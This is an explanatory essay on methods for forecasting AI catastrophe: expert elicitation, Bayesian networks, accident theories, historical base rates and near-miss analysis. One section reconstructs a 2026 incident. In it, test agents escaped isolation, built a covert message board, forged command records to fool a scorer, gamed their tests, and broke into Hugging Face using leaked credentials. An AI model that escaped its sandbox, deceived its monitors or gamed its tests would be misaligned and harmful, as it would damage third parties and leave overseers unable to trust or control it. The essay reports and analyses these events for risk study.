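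The analysts combine these curves by Monte Carlo simulation, the repeated random sampling that Bates used on Carlsmith's premises. If 150 of 10,000 runs produce more than $1 billion of damage, the estimated probability of exceeding that sum is 1.5 per cent. The estimate reflects the experts' uncertainty, but the simulation can't correct an error they all share.

As a check, the team secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and asked a cybersecurity expert to review all twelve. He objected to all three falsified ones. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single expert in a field with a long record of attacks. Few people know both AI and the relevant field well, so Murray and colleagues also experiment with using language models to simulate experts. Jackson and colleagues think it could be circular to ask AI systems to judge how dangerous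 AI systems are.

### Dependence and feedback

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each item has a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes. Analysts can use a network to represent a common cause explicitly. In the earlier example, arrows would run from the loss of emergency response to each of the three routes. When analysts get new evidence about any item, they can use the network to update the probabilities of the others.

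The tables can become very large. Analysts must estimate 8 probabilities for an item with three yes-or-no causes and 1,024 for one with ten. The arrows in a standard network also can't form a loop, so it can't directly represent Bales's account, in which disinformation could damage the economy, unemployment could leave people feeling alienated, and alienated people could become easier to deceive. Analysts can add a separate copy of each item for every year, so that disinformation in 2027 affects unemployment in 2028, which affects disinformation in 2029. But each extra year adds probabilities to estimate.

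Jackson and colleagues' paper, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current models assume their parameters are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. For instance, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. The number of possible pairwise correlations grows quickly. There are n(n − 1)/2 for n parameters, so five parameters have 10 and ten have 45.

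As with the developer's three safeguards, ignoring these links can make an estimate far too low. But estimating all 45 correlations may not help if each is little more than a guess. The workshop's participants were sceptical of adding detail that the data can't support, and favoured building several models with different assumptions and comparing the results. Even if two models give different estimates of the expected damage, the same one of three safeguards might reduce it most in both, and that could be enough for somebody choosing a safeguard.

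### Misuse and loss of control

These methods are most developed for misuse. Murray and colleagues have tested theirs mainly on cyberattacks, where analysts can draw on past incidents and established lists of attackers' techniques. They intend it to cover loss of control too, but the third step has no direct equivalent there, because without AI there is no risk of losing control of it. They don't claim it applies to diffuse harms that build up through cascading effects, so it doesn't yet cover the routes that Kasirzadeh and Bales describe. The workshop paper also concentrates on cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and covers only some forms of loss of control. Wisakanto and colleagues aim to include effects that spread through society, but estimate these effects in broad bands.

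A forecaster who combines these methods will therefore have much better evidence for some routes than for others. Suppose the estimated probability of catastrophe is between 1 and 2 per cent for misuse, based on modelling, but ranges from 0.1 to 10 per cent for takeover. Even if the forecaster knew the misuse figure exactly, almost all of the uncertainty about the total would remain.

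## Reconstructing past failures to find sequences and pressures

Forecasters estimating the risk of losing control of AI have no long record of attacks, but they have a few failures that left detailed evidence. Historians and accident investigators have methods for working out why a single event happened. Forecasters can use these methods to identify conditions and pressures that belong in a chain or a fault tree, although one case is not enough to estimate their probabilities.

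### Testing an explanation of one case

An investigator starts with a timeline of what happened and who knew about it at the time. The order of events rules out some explanations, since a cause cannot come after its effect. The investigator then states a counterfactual for each step, or what would have happened if that step had gone differently. A good counterfactual changes as little as possible and follows the consequences forward, including other ways events could have led to the same outcome. If an electrician had repaired the faulty socket in the burnt house, there would have been no fire that night, but a landlord who saves money on wiring may have left another faulty socket that could have started one in June.

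In process tracing, political scientists search within a case for evidence that favors one explanation over another. Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) distinguishes several tests. A hoop test checks for something the explanation requires, so failing it seriously weakens the explanation, but passing does not confirm it. A smoking-gun test looks for something that would be very hard to explain in any other way. Finding it nearly proves the explanation, while its absence is only weak evidence against it.

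The difference comes from how likely the evidence would be if the explanation were false. Suppose an investigator thinks there is an even chance that the wiring caused the fire:

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the wiring was to blame | Chance if it was not | Probability that the wiring was to blame, if found | Probability if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fire began beside a socket (hoop) | 95% | 40% | 70% | 8% |
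| A camera recorded the socket sparking first (smoking gun) | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

The investigator should decide what each explanation predicts before looking at the evidence. Otherwise, they can easily argue that almost any fact is what their favoured explanation predicted.

### Was war likely in 1914 whatever the trigger?

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb nationalist, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Another conspirator had thrown a bomb at the archduke that morning and missed. Princip got his chance because the archduke's driver took a wrong turning and stopped the car close to him. In early July Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary, which sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war on it five days later. Russia mobilised, Germany declared war on Russia and France, and Britain joined the war on 4 August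 after German troops entered Belgium.

The wrong turn is a good counterfactual because it is so small. Without it, the archduke would probably have left Sarajevo alive, and historians disagree about what would have followed.

The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argues in *Contingency, Catalysts, and International System Change* (2000) that Europe might well have avoided a general war. In his account, three largely independent chains of events had made German, Austrian and Russian leaders willing to take risks they had previously refused. German generals feared that Russian rearmament would make their war plan unworkable by about 1917. Austrian leaders had watched Serbia grow during the Balkan Wars and thought Slav nationalism could break up their empire. Russian leaders had backed down over Bosnia in 1909 and felt unable to do so again. Lebow thinks these chains came together only briefly,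 and that a few years later Germany would have had to adopt a more cautious strategy.

He also thinks the assassination did much more than provide an excuse for war, because Franz Ferdinand was one of the most influential opponents of war with Serbia and might have prevented it.

Other accounts emphasise standing pressures, such as rival alliances, the arms race, and war plans that favoured whoever mobilised first. In *A Streetcar Named Sarajevo* (2003), William R. Thompson replies to Lebow that the chains were not independent, because the rivalries between the great powers intensified one another. His title alludes to the American official McGeorge Bundy, who compared attacks on US forces in Vietnam to streetcars, because anyone who misses one can wait for the next.

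If pressure made war likely whatever the trigger, there should have been other possible triggers. The pressure account passes this hoop test, because the powers had also confronted one another over Morocco in 1905 and 1911, Bosnia in 1908 and the Balkans in 1912. But none of these crises led to a general war, so a crisis alone was not enough. Defenders of the account also have to show that leaders became more willing to fight from one crisis to the next.

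The strongest evidence that the assassination was important is an Austrian memorandum. Franz von Matscheko, a foreign ministry official, finished it four days before the shooting. In it, he recommended a diplomatic campaign against Serbia. After the assassination, the government revised the memorandum and sent it to Berlin when seeking German support for military action.

The German evidence is more ambiguous. At a meeting in December 1912, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told the Kaiser that war was unavoidable and the sooner it came the better. The historian Fritz Fischer and his followers saw this meeting as evidence that Germany's leaders were already planning a war, but an admiral who attended wrote in his diary that almost nothing had come of it. Lebow's case is therefore stronger for Vienna, where the assassination visibly changed policy, than for Berlin, where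 some generals had wanted an early war long before the assassination.

A forecaster mainly needs to know how long the pressure will last, because that affects how much preventing one crisis reduces the risk of war. Suppose a continent has five serious crises in a decade. If strong pressures give each one a 30 per cent chance of causing a war, the chance of war over the decade is 83 per cent. Preventing one crisis lowers that only to 76 per cent, so it mostly delays the war. But if only one crisis falls in a dangerous period, with a 30 per cent chance of war against 2 per cent for each of the others, the chance over the decade is 35 per cent, and preventing that crisis lowers it to 8 per cent.

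The same reasoning applies to AI. Stopping a company from releasing a dangerous system achieves little if competition leads another company to release a similar one a year later, unless researchers learn in the meantime how to make such systems safe.

### Pressures inside organisations

*Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (not Norman Rasmussen, who led the reactor study), explains how an organisation can move towards an accident without anyone choosing to take a serious risk. It describes an organisation working within three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, its staff have more work than they can manage if it crosses the second, and it has an accident if it crosses the third. Managers stay away from the first by cutting costs, and staff stay away from the second by finding easier ways to work. Both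 tend to push the organisation towards the third, which nobody can see clearly. For example, when a crew skips a check to save ten minutes and comes to no harm, the shorter procedure becomes the usual one, and the next shortcut starts from there.

An industry that became safer as competition increased would count against this account. American airlines may be an example, since their fatal accident rate kept falling after Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978. Rasmussen allowed for safety campaigns that counteract drift, and perhaps regulators and manufacturers played that role for the airlines. But if the theory attributes every accident to drift and every safe year to resistance against drift, no accident record could disprove it. To make it testable, an analyst could choose a measure in advance, such as the share of required checks that staff skip, and predict that it will rise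 when deadlines tighten.

The sociologist Charles Perrow put less weight on cost-cutting in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect one another in ways that neither designers nor operators expect. The other is tight coupling, meaning that a disturbance spreads quickly, with little slack or time to correct it. His leading example was Three Mile Island, where small faults combined and misled the operators. Safety devices can make matters worse, because each one adds complexity.

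Critics point out that there is no agreed way to measure either property, so an analyst can decide after an accident that the system must have been complex. Perrow also calls accidents "inevitable" without saying how often they should happen, so fifty years without one would not refute him. Researchers who studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers found that some complex and hazardous organisations have very few accidents. That record is some evidence against Perrow's pessimism, but it doesn't prove him wrong about the next fifty years.

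The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket. Engineers had found damage to the joints' rubber seals after earlier flights, but each time they analysed it and judged it acceptable, and the flights continued. Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to treat a departure from the original design as normal because nothing terrible has followed.

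A rival explanation is that managers knew the launch was dangerous and took the risk to keep to the schedule. This does not easily explain why NASA's staff had openly documented their decisions to accept the damage, since people who think they are breaking the rules rarely keep such careful records. But on the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather, and their managers overruled them after NASA officials objected. That fits the rival explanation at least as well as Vaughan's.

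Normalisation is also hard to recognise in advance, because it looks much like learning from experience. The shuttle had returned safely from all 24 missions before Challenger's last. If the true chance of disaster had been 1 in 25 per mission, the chance of 24 safe returns would still have been 38 per cent. The engineers' confidence would then have been badly mistaken, even though it would have looked reasonable to many people.

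### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent here is a language model that works through a long task with software tools. OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of whether a system can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

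A technical report that OpenAI published in August traces the sequence back to May:

- **8 to 26 May.** During training, an agent could not finish a task without the internet, so it tried to get access through a shared service that supplied software packages. It failed, but others later succeeded, and agents also began using the service to leave one another messages. An internal team noticed some of this activity.
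- **26 to 27 June.** Agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the service. Responders followed up an alert and found the improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test.
- **4 to 7 July.** Heavy use by the agents made the service fail. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaws it had found and restarted the tests.
- **8 to 9 July.** Agents created a new message board by a different method and reached the internet through a different flaw.
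- **10 to 13 July.** Agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and used them to begin breaking into the company's systems.
- **16 to 20 July.** Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI investigated an internal alert on 19 July and connected the two events the next day.

The best outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked with one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

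METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. In July Fortune (2026) had reported that they were looking for answers to their test, but as a main motive that fails a hoop test, because it requires that they did not already have the answers. METR found that within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. They thought that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it and would fail them for cheating.

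OpenAI's report still describes the attack as a search for solutions. METR's explanation is better on this point because it accounts for why agents that had the answers kept going. But it isn't certain, because the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long or nearly so. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the agents had misled its investigators.

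The check that the agents expected did not exist. According to METR, they could have submitted the answers they had generated and passed. If they had known this, they would have had much less reason to attack Hugging Face, but they would still have been cheating, and OpenAI might have recorded false scores without noticing.

OpenAI's repairs in early July were a natural test of another counterfactual, in which somebody closes the agents' way out. The company blocked the flaws it knew about, and agents found another within days. Removing one opportunity only delayed the event because the agents still had a reason to look for others, just as averting one crisis would only have delayed war in a Europe ready for it.

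Much of that reason came from tasks that agents could not complete honestly. In OpenAI's tests, no model had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some of them are probably impossible. These tasks were 22 per cent of the total but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Removing the impossible tasks would probably have prevented more than fixing any single flaw. It might not have prevented everything, because agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked, and hard but possible tasks take a long time too.

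| Part of the reconstruction | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Conditions present | Agents could find unknown flaws in software. Some had impossible tasks. A shared service connected agents that OpenAI meant to isolate. OpenAI had switched off some production safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. |
| Pressures | Training had rewarded persistence and some forms of cheating. California alleges that OpenAI put growth and speed above safety. |
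| Safeguards that failed | Agents got round the barriers between them and the limits on internet access. Alerts in June and July did not end the tests for good. |
| Safeguards that held | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. An attempted change to its private code never reached a release. OpenAI's alert on 19 July led it to stop the tests. |
| Conditions for a catastrophe that were absent | The agents wanted better test scores and showed no sign of seeking lasting power. They did not control services on which people's lives depend. OpenAI could still shut them down. |

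The last row matters most for forecasting catastrophe, and some of its conditions were closer to being met than others. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had made the record show one command while they ran another. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and the examples were small and easy to spot, but an agent that wanted to avoid shutdown could use the same technique to deceive a human investigator.

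The investigation cannot be used to estimate how likely such an agent is, because its terms excluded the question of whether these agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to study that question in future incidents, and to find out whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

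### Bad luck or standing pressure

OpenAI attributes the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in November 2026 and called the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth and rapid development above safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet tested the allegations.

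This is much the same disagreement as the one about 1914. If the attack needed a rare combination of events, agents should seldom escape when that combination is absent. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California's complaint alleges another escape on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, in which an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot. The complaint says that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours.

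Contacting a chatbot is far less serious than breaking into a company, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still describes the July attack as its most severe known case. A reasonable reading is that persistent pressures explain why agents keep trying to get out, and the unusual combination of circumstances in July why hundreds of them attacked the same company.

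The best evidence of pressure comes from how OpenAI trained the agents. The company reviewed one training run that helped produce the main model and found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of its infrastructure became more common as the run went on. Some of those attempts earned a reward, which encouraged more of them. Scoring may have added to the problem. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian article that relays reporting by Fortune, describes an analysis by the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors. They found that an agent unable to solve a task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating by the scorer, so trying to cheat could not lower its mark.

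The evidence for pressure on OpenAI's staff is weaker. They restarted the tests a day after finishing their repairs. Rasmussen would expect this of people under pressure to keep work moving, but people who believed the repairs had worked would do the same. An internal message ordering a restart to meet a release date would be conclusive evidence of pressure, and such a message could come out in the lawsuit if it exists.

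Vaughan's account only partly fits. On-call staff let the June test continue after finding the message board, as if it were an acceptable oddity. However, OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand the board's significance. People cannot come to accept a rule violation they don't know about, so poor communication explains the leaders' inaction at least as well as normalisation does.

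Perrow's idea of complexity fits better, since a service for delivering software linked agents that nobody had meant to connect. Tight coupling does not fit the early stages, because staff had weeks to act on what happened in May and June. It fits the attack itself more closely, because once agents could run code on a single Hugging Face machine, they gained administrator control across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

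### What a precedent can show

With extensive help from an AI system, the economist James Miller has compiled a long catalogue of historical precedents for thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong. He uses Francisco Pizarro's conquest of the Inca Empire to show how a small group with an advantage in planning and coordination can take over a large society. Pizarro had only a few hundred men, but he captured the emperor Atahualpa and exploited a civil war among people already weakened by disease. Miller's example of a slower loss of control is the East India Company, which began as a trading firm and ended up collecting taxes, making laws and commanding an army in India.

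Miller also includes cases without conscious ambition. For example, a tumour diverts the body's blood supply and evades its immune system, although cancer cells have no desires. Such cases answer the objection that a machine would need a human-like desire for power to behave in a power-seeking way.

A precedent is good evidence that a mechanism can operate, but it doesn't show how often it does. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a small group could ever take over a much larger society by such means, and a 5 per cent chance that an AI would do so if it were possible, so the sceptic's overall estimate for an AI takeover of this kind is 1 per cent. Learning about Pizarro should raise the first probability to 100 per cent and the overall estimate to 5 per cent. Learning about Hernán Cortés's conquest of the Aztecs can't raise the first probability further, and it could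 change the second only if the sceptic also considered how many similar attempts had failed.

Many attempts at conquest failed, and a catalogue of successful takeovers leaves them out. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four of them reached Mexico, eight years later. His men also had guns, steel and horses, so these advantages did not guarantee a conquest.

An analogy also requires both cases to meet the same conditions. Pizarro benefited from a civil war and an epidemic, and Cortés had tens of thousands of local allies who wanted to defeat the Aztecs. A forecaster who applies either case to AI should ask what would take the place of those allies. An AI system might instead rely on people it had paid, persuaded or deceived, and the forecaster can then estimate how likely it is to find enough of them. A precedent can thus help complete a list of conditions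 even when it doesn't show how probable they are.

### Hindsight and selected cases

People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a description of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of several outcomes had been before the event. People who did not know the result put the probability of a British victory at about a third on average, while those he had told that the British won put it at well over half.

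Reports on the Hugging Face attack can lead readers to make the same mistake. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. This is true, but a timeline of those signs leaves out the alerts that no attack followed. If a security team receives 400 alerts a year and one of them precedes a disaster, an investigator working backwards will find a warning before every disaster, but for the person on call, the chance that any given alert precedes one is 1 in 400.

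A fair judgement therefore depends on what the alert revealed at the time. Responders had already traced the 27 June alert to agents that were using a shared service to communicate and move through the network. That gave them good reason to pause the test, even without knowing about the later attack. A failed attempt to reach the internet alone, like the one on 8 May, would have given them much weaker grounds for a pause.

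The choice of cases causes a second error. Investigators mostly study failures, so they learn what failures have in common without learning whether successes have it too. Suppose all 20 disasters in a study happened under deadline pressure. Investigators can't tell from those cases alone whether deadline pressure is a useful warning sign, because that depends on how common it was in comparable projects that ended well. It is useful if only 30 per cent of those projects were under the same pressure, but it hardly distinguishes the two groups if 90 per cent were.

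METR's figures show how much selection can matter. Among 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 or so attackers were less than 4 per cent of the total. The first figure covers only agents that had already found the board and stayed there. OpenAI selected the transcripts it gave METR by searching for use of the board or signs of the intrusion. That suited an investigation of the attack but left out any agents that faced an impossible task and gave up. Researchers who want to know what makes agents break rules need to study those agents too.

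Even the list of failures may be incomplete. California's complaint says that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but told investigators about more than 80, according to IBTimes UK. If companies are more likely to publish serious incidents, outsiders will overestimate how severe a typical incident is and underestimate how often incidents happen. Analysts who want to measure the effect of deadline pressure can avoid part of this problem by choosing projects according to their deadlines, before learning how they turned out.

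## Using historical frequencies for an event that has never happened

A base-rate forecast starts with a reference class, which is a group of cases that the forecaster chose without looking at how they ended. The base rate is the share of those cases that ended in the outcome being forecast. If 10 of a town's 2,000 houses burn in a typical year, the base rate of fire is 0.5 per cent a year. An insurer might raise that to 1 per cent for a house with old wiring, because such houses burn twice as often as average.

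Forecasters of AI catastrophe also choose a reference class, count, and adjust for differences, but they have no similar records for estimating how large the adjustment should be.

### Eleven catastrophes since 1500

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt applies the method to Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour. He divided each death toll by the world's population when the event began, and kept the events that killed at least 1 per cent of humanity within a decade. He found eleven since 1500, a rate of about 2 per cent a year. His draft, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, lists them.

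| Type | Events since 1500 | Share of humanity killed |
|---|---|---|
| Famine | India 1630–32, 1783–84 and 1789–93; Bengal 1769–73; several continents 1876–79; China 1907–11 | 1.2 to 1.4% each |
| Epidemic | Smallpox in Mexico 1519–20; a fever called cocoliztli in Mexico 1545–48; influenza 1918–20 | 1.3%, 1.7% and 2.2% |
| War | First World War; Second World War | 1.1% and 3.1% |

The rate depends heavily on the period. Four of the events happened between 1907 and 1945 and none has happened since, so counting only from 1900 to 1945 gives almost 9 per cent a year, while counting from 1946 gives zero. Gaps in older records probably make some centuries look safer than they were. The death tolls are uncertain too. Steinhardt's notes give 29 million deaths for the Great Chinese Famine of 1959–61, just under 1 per cent of humanity, but some historians estimate many more.

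A forecaster can make some adjustments by recounting the events. Six of the eleven were famines, so if better farming and storage have ended famines on that scale, excluding them lowers the rate to about 1 per cent a year.

For disasters that kill a tenth of humanity, Steinhardt gives a rate of 0.2 per cent a year, or about 5 per cent over 25 years. No event since 1500 was that deadly, so he takes this rate from a curve in which frequency, above his threshold, is roughly inversely proportional to the share of people killed. A disaster ten times as deadly should therefore be a tenth as frequent. A direct count gives about half his rate, because his full list has two such events in some 2,000 years, the Plague of Justinian and the Black Death. The curve also can't be right for the most deadly disasters, because extending it to the death of everyone would predict an extinction every 5,000 years,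 and *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000.

### From past causes to new technologies

Steinhardt sorts the causes of these disasters, and of extinctions among other species, into a few groups. Large natural events, such as changes in climate, are regional or global from the start. New organisms that the victims have no defences against, such as the smallpox virus in Mexico, reach that scale by copying themselves. Groups of people seeking land, resources or power reach it by coordinating.

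He argues that novelty alone is no reason to expect a catastrophe from a technology, since people have invented a great many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe by his definition. He therefore looks for technologies that share properties with past causes of catastrophes. For example, engineered pathogens copy themselves, and nuclear weapons can do as much damage as a natural disaster and make the worst possible war worse.

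AI resembles two of the groups. A system can copy itself and adapt quickly to new data, and developers could train systems to coordinate in far larger numbers than the groups of about 150 people that humans evolved to live in. AI could also put many people out of work and so cause political unrest, which contributed to several earlier disasters. But Steinhardt notes that AI could also help researchers prevent famines and could calm politics by making people richer.

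He concludes that AI adds about 10 percentage points to the 5 per cent chance of losing a tenth of humanity within 25 years, so the adjustment for AI makes up two thirds of the total. The 5 per cent comes mainly from historical data and partly from the curve, but the 10 points are a personal estimate that he defends with separate arguments. His list of properties explains why he adjusts upwards but doesn't determine by how much.

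### Choosing a different class

Other classes give very different rates, partly because they concern different outcomes.

| Reference class | Outcome | Cases | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All disasters since 1500 | 1% of humanity dies within a decade | 11 | 2% |
| Wars since 1500 | The same | 2 | 0.4% |
| New technologies | The same | 0 | 0% |
| Species in the fossil record | Extinction | About one per species per million years | 0.0001% |
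| Mammals 50,000 to 10,000 years ago | Extinction | 34% of species | 0.001% |

World wars are a natural reference class for a forecaster who expects an AI catastrophe to involve opponents that plan and respond to each other. However, their historical rate is based on only two wars, which began in Europe 25 years apart, and governments have since acquired nuclear weapons that may deter them from starting a third.

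The record of extinct species is useful because it includes the outcome being forecast. But a typical species has a much smaller range than humanity, and some species in the fossil record disappeared only because they evolved into new ones. Large mammals that encountered human hunters may be a closer match for people who encounter a more capable rival. Steinhardt reports in a draft that 67 per cent of these species died out in Australasia, compared with 5 per cent in southern Africa and Arabia, where the animals had evolved alongside humans and their ancestors. A forecaster who starts from 67 per cent assumes that AI will compete with people and outmatch them, which is most of what the forecast needs to establish.

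AI seems to belong in the class of new technologies, whose record is reassuring because none is counted as having killed 1 per cent of humanity. But most of these technologies, such as the bicycle, could never have killed that many people. The count of zero also depends on whether the world wars are attributed to the railways, machine guns and aircraft used to fight them. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an April 2026 essay by Ben Landau-Taylor, gives some support to the count of zero. According to the essay, the Second World War killed about 7 per cent of Europeans, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War did with pikes and muskets, and new weapons such as tanks and aircraft probably caused less than a tenth of the deaths.

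Landau-Taylor's own reference class is popular predictions that technology will destroy civilisation. Since the First World War, people have expected that bombing, radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming would destroy it, but it has survived. He thinks these predictions follow a pattern in which intellectuals show that a catastrophe is possible in principle, popularisers present it as imminent, and the public loses interest after twenty or thirty years. If people are drawn to such stories whether or not they are true, the popularity of a new one is weak evidence for it.

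Some of these predictions may have failed because people acted on them. Landau-Taylor himself credits air scrubbers, waste treatment and government mandates with solving most of the pollution problem. Others could yet come true, since nuclear weapons still exist. Whether a prediction failed also depends on the threshold for catastrophe. Politicians in the 1930s predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. Landau-Taylor counts this as a failure, but the Second World War is the deadliest of Steinhardt's eleven catastrophes. Landau-Taylor doesn't turn his list into a probability, and he accepts that readers should evaluate each prediction on its technical merits.

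A historical frequency also depends on how time is measured. Steinhardt observes that the world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did in the nineteen centuries before. Of the sixteen catastrophes on his list since the year 1, about half should fall after 1900 if catastrophes kept pace with economic growth, but only one if they occurred at a constant rate per year. The actual number is four, but the poorer records of earlier centuries probably inflate the recent share, and Steinhardt doubts that economic growth is the right measure of time.

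A forecaster who can't decide between reference classes can give each a weight and average their frequencies. If they give a 10 per cent weight to a class in which 67 per cent of cases ended in extinction, and the rest to a class in which almost none did, the average is about 6.7 per cent. Nearly all of that comes from the first class, so the forecaster should spend most of their effort justifying the 10 per cent weight.

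### What ten quiet years show

A record with no catastrophes still contains some information. Suppose the risk is the same every year, at p, and what happens in one year doesn't affect the next. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is then (1 − p)<sup>10</sup>. To find the highest risk compatible with the record at the 95 per cent level, set that probability to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)<sup>10</sup> = 0.05

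1 − p = 0.05<sup>1/10</sup> = 0.741

p = 0.259, or about 26 per cent

If the annual risk of catastrophe were above 26 per cent, ten years would pass without one less than 5 per cent of the time. By this standard, ten years without a catastrophe are consistent with any lower risk, including zero. The probability that the risk is below 26 per cent also depends on what the forecaster had reason to believe beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95 per cent. For longer records the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of years, so a century without a catastrophe is still consistent with a risk of 3 per cent a year.

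The same formula also works when we count cases instead of years. Seven failed predictions of doom are compatible with as many as 35 per cent of such predictions coming true. If fifty major technologies have caused no catastrophe, the upper limit is about 6 per cent per technology. If only three of them could ever have caused one, the limit is 63 per cent.

Years without a catastrophe are good evidence against very high annual risks. A forecaster who starts out thinking that annual risks of 20 per cent and 1 per cent are equally likely should, after ten such years, put the probability of the lower one at 89 per cent. But the same ten years barely help to distinguish 1 per cent from 0.1 per cent, because they would raise the probability of the lower figure only from 50 to 52 per cent. Carlsmith's original estimate of 5 per cent by 2070 is equivalent to about 0.1 per cent a year, so a decade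 without a catastrophe would provide little evidence for or against it.

The assumption of constant risk is hard to defend for AI, because developers replace their systems with more capable ones every year. Suppose the annual risk of catastrophe starts at 0.01 per cent and doubles each year. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for the first ten years is about 90 per cent, the same as with a constant annual risk of 1 per cent. In the eleventh year, however, the risk is about 10 per cent.

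The forecaster should also leave out years in which a necessary condition was missing. The AI systems of 2016 could not have organised anything like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, so the absence of a catastrophe in 2016 is no evidence about what systems with that ability will do. Counting all seventy years since researchers founded the field in 1956 gives a limit of about 4 per cent, while counting only the last four gives 53 per cent.

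### Records that only survivors can read

Anyone who examines the historical record will find that humanity has not gone extinct, however high the risk was, because extinction would have left nobody to examine it. This is an observer selection effect, a bias that arises when some outcomes leave nobody to observe them.

If 1,000 planets each face a 1 per cent risk of extinction a year and another 1,000 face a 0.01 per cent risk, about 366 of the first group and 990 of the second will still have inhabitants after a century. The inhabitants of every surviving planet will have a record of a hundred years without an extinction, so they can't tell from that record alone which group their planet belongs to.

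Some philosophers think the historians should treat their own survival as evidence. Since 73 per cent of the surviving planets are safe, the historians should then lean towards thinking that theirs is too. Other philosophers think the historians should take their survival as given, because they could not have observed anything else, so the quiet century should not change their estimate of whether their planet is safe.

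The effect is strongest for extinction, because no one would be left to record it. People survived each of Steinhardt's eleven disasters and wrote about them, and many people could also survive a permanent loss of human control over AI. The fossil record of other species is mostly free of this problem, which is another reason to consult it despite its poor fit.

### Near misses at nuclear plants

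In a near miss, some but not all of the conditions for a disaster are met. Forecasters can use near misses as partial data by splitting the rate of disaster in two:

rate of disaster = rate of near misses × P(disaster | near miss)

If a fault occurs once in 100 reactor-years and damages the core one time in 500, it causes core damage once in 50,000 reactor-years. The fault may have occurred often enough to be counted even if it has never damaged a core.

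The panel that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study in 1978 recommended this kind of analysis, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began its accident precursor programme the following year, after the Three Mile Island accident. Analysts enter the failures that occurred into a model of the plant built from event trees and fault trees, then calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. The Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) generally counts an event as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

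In February 1996, for example, an electrical fault during a storm cut the outside power supply to a reactor at the Catawba plant in South Carolina. A breaker then failed to close, so one of the emergency generators could not supply its equipment for almost two and a half hours. The commission put the chance of core damage at 2 in 1,000. It put the chance at 6 in 1,000 for a group of faults that inspectors found at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002, including corrosion of the reactor vessel's lid.

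The programme's first study examined about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors. Sattison (2004) recounts in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* that the analysts estimated one case of severe core damage per 435 reactor-years. That is about 46 times the Reactor Safety Study's rate for core melt, which is not quite the same outcome as severe core damage. For 1980 and 1981, the analysts found about as many precursors each year, but fewer safeguards failed together, and the estimated rate of severe core damage was one-fourteenth of the earlier estimate.

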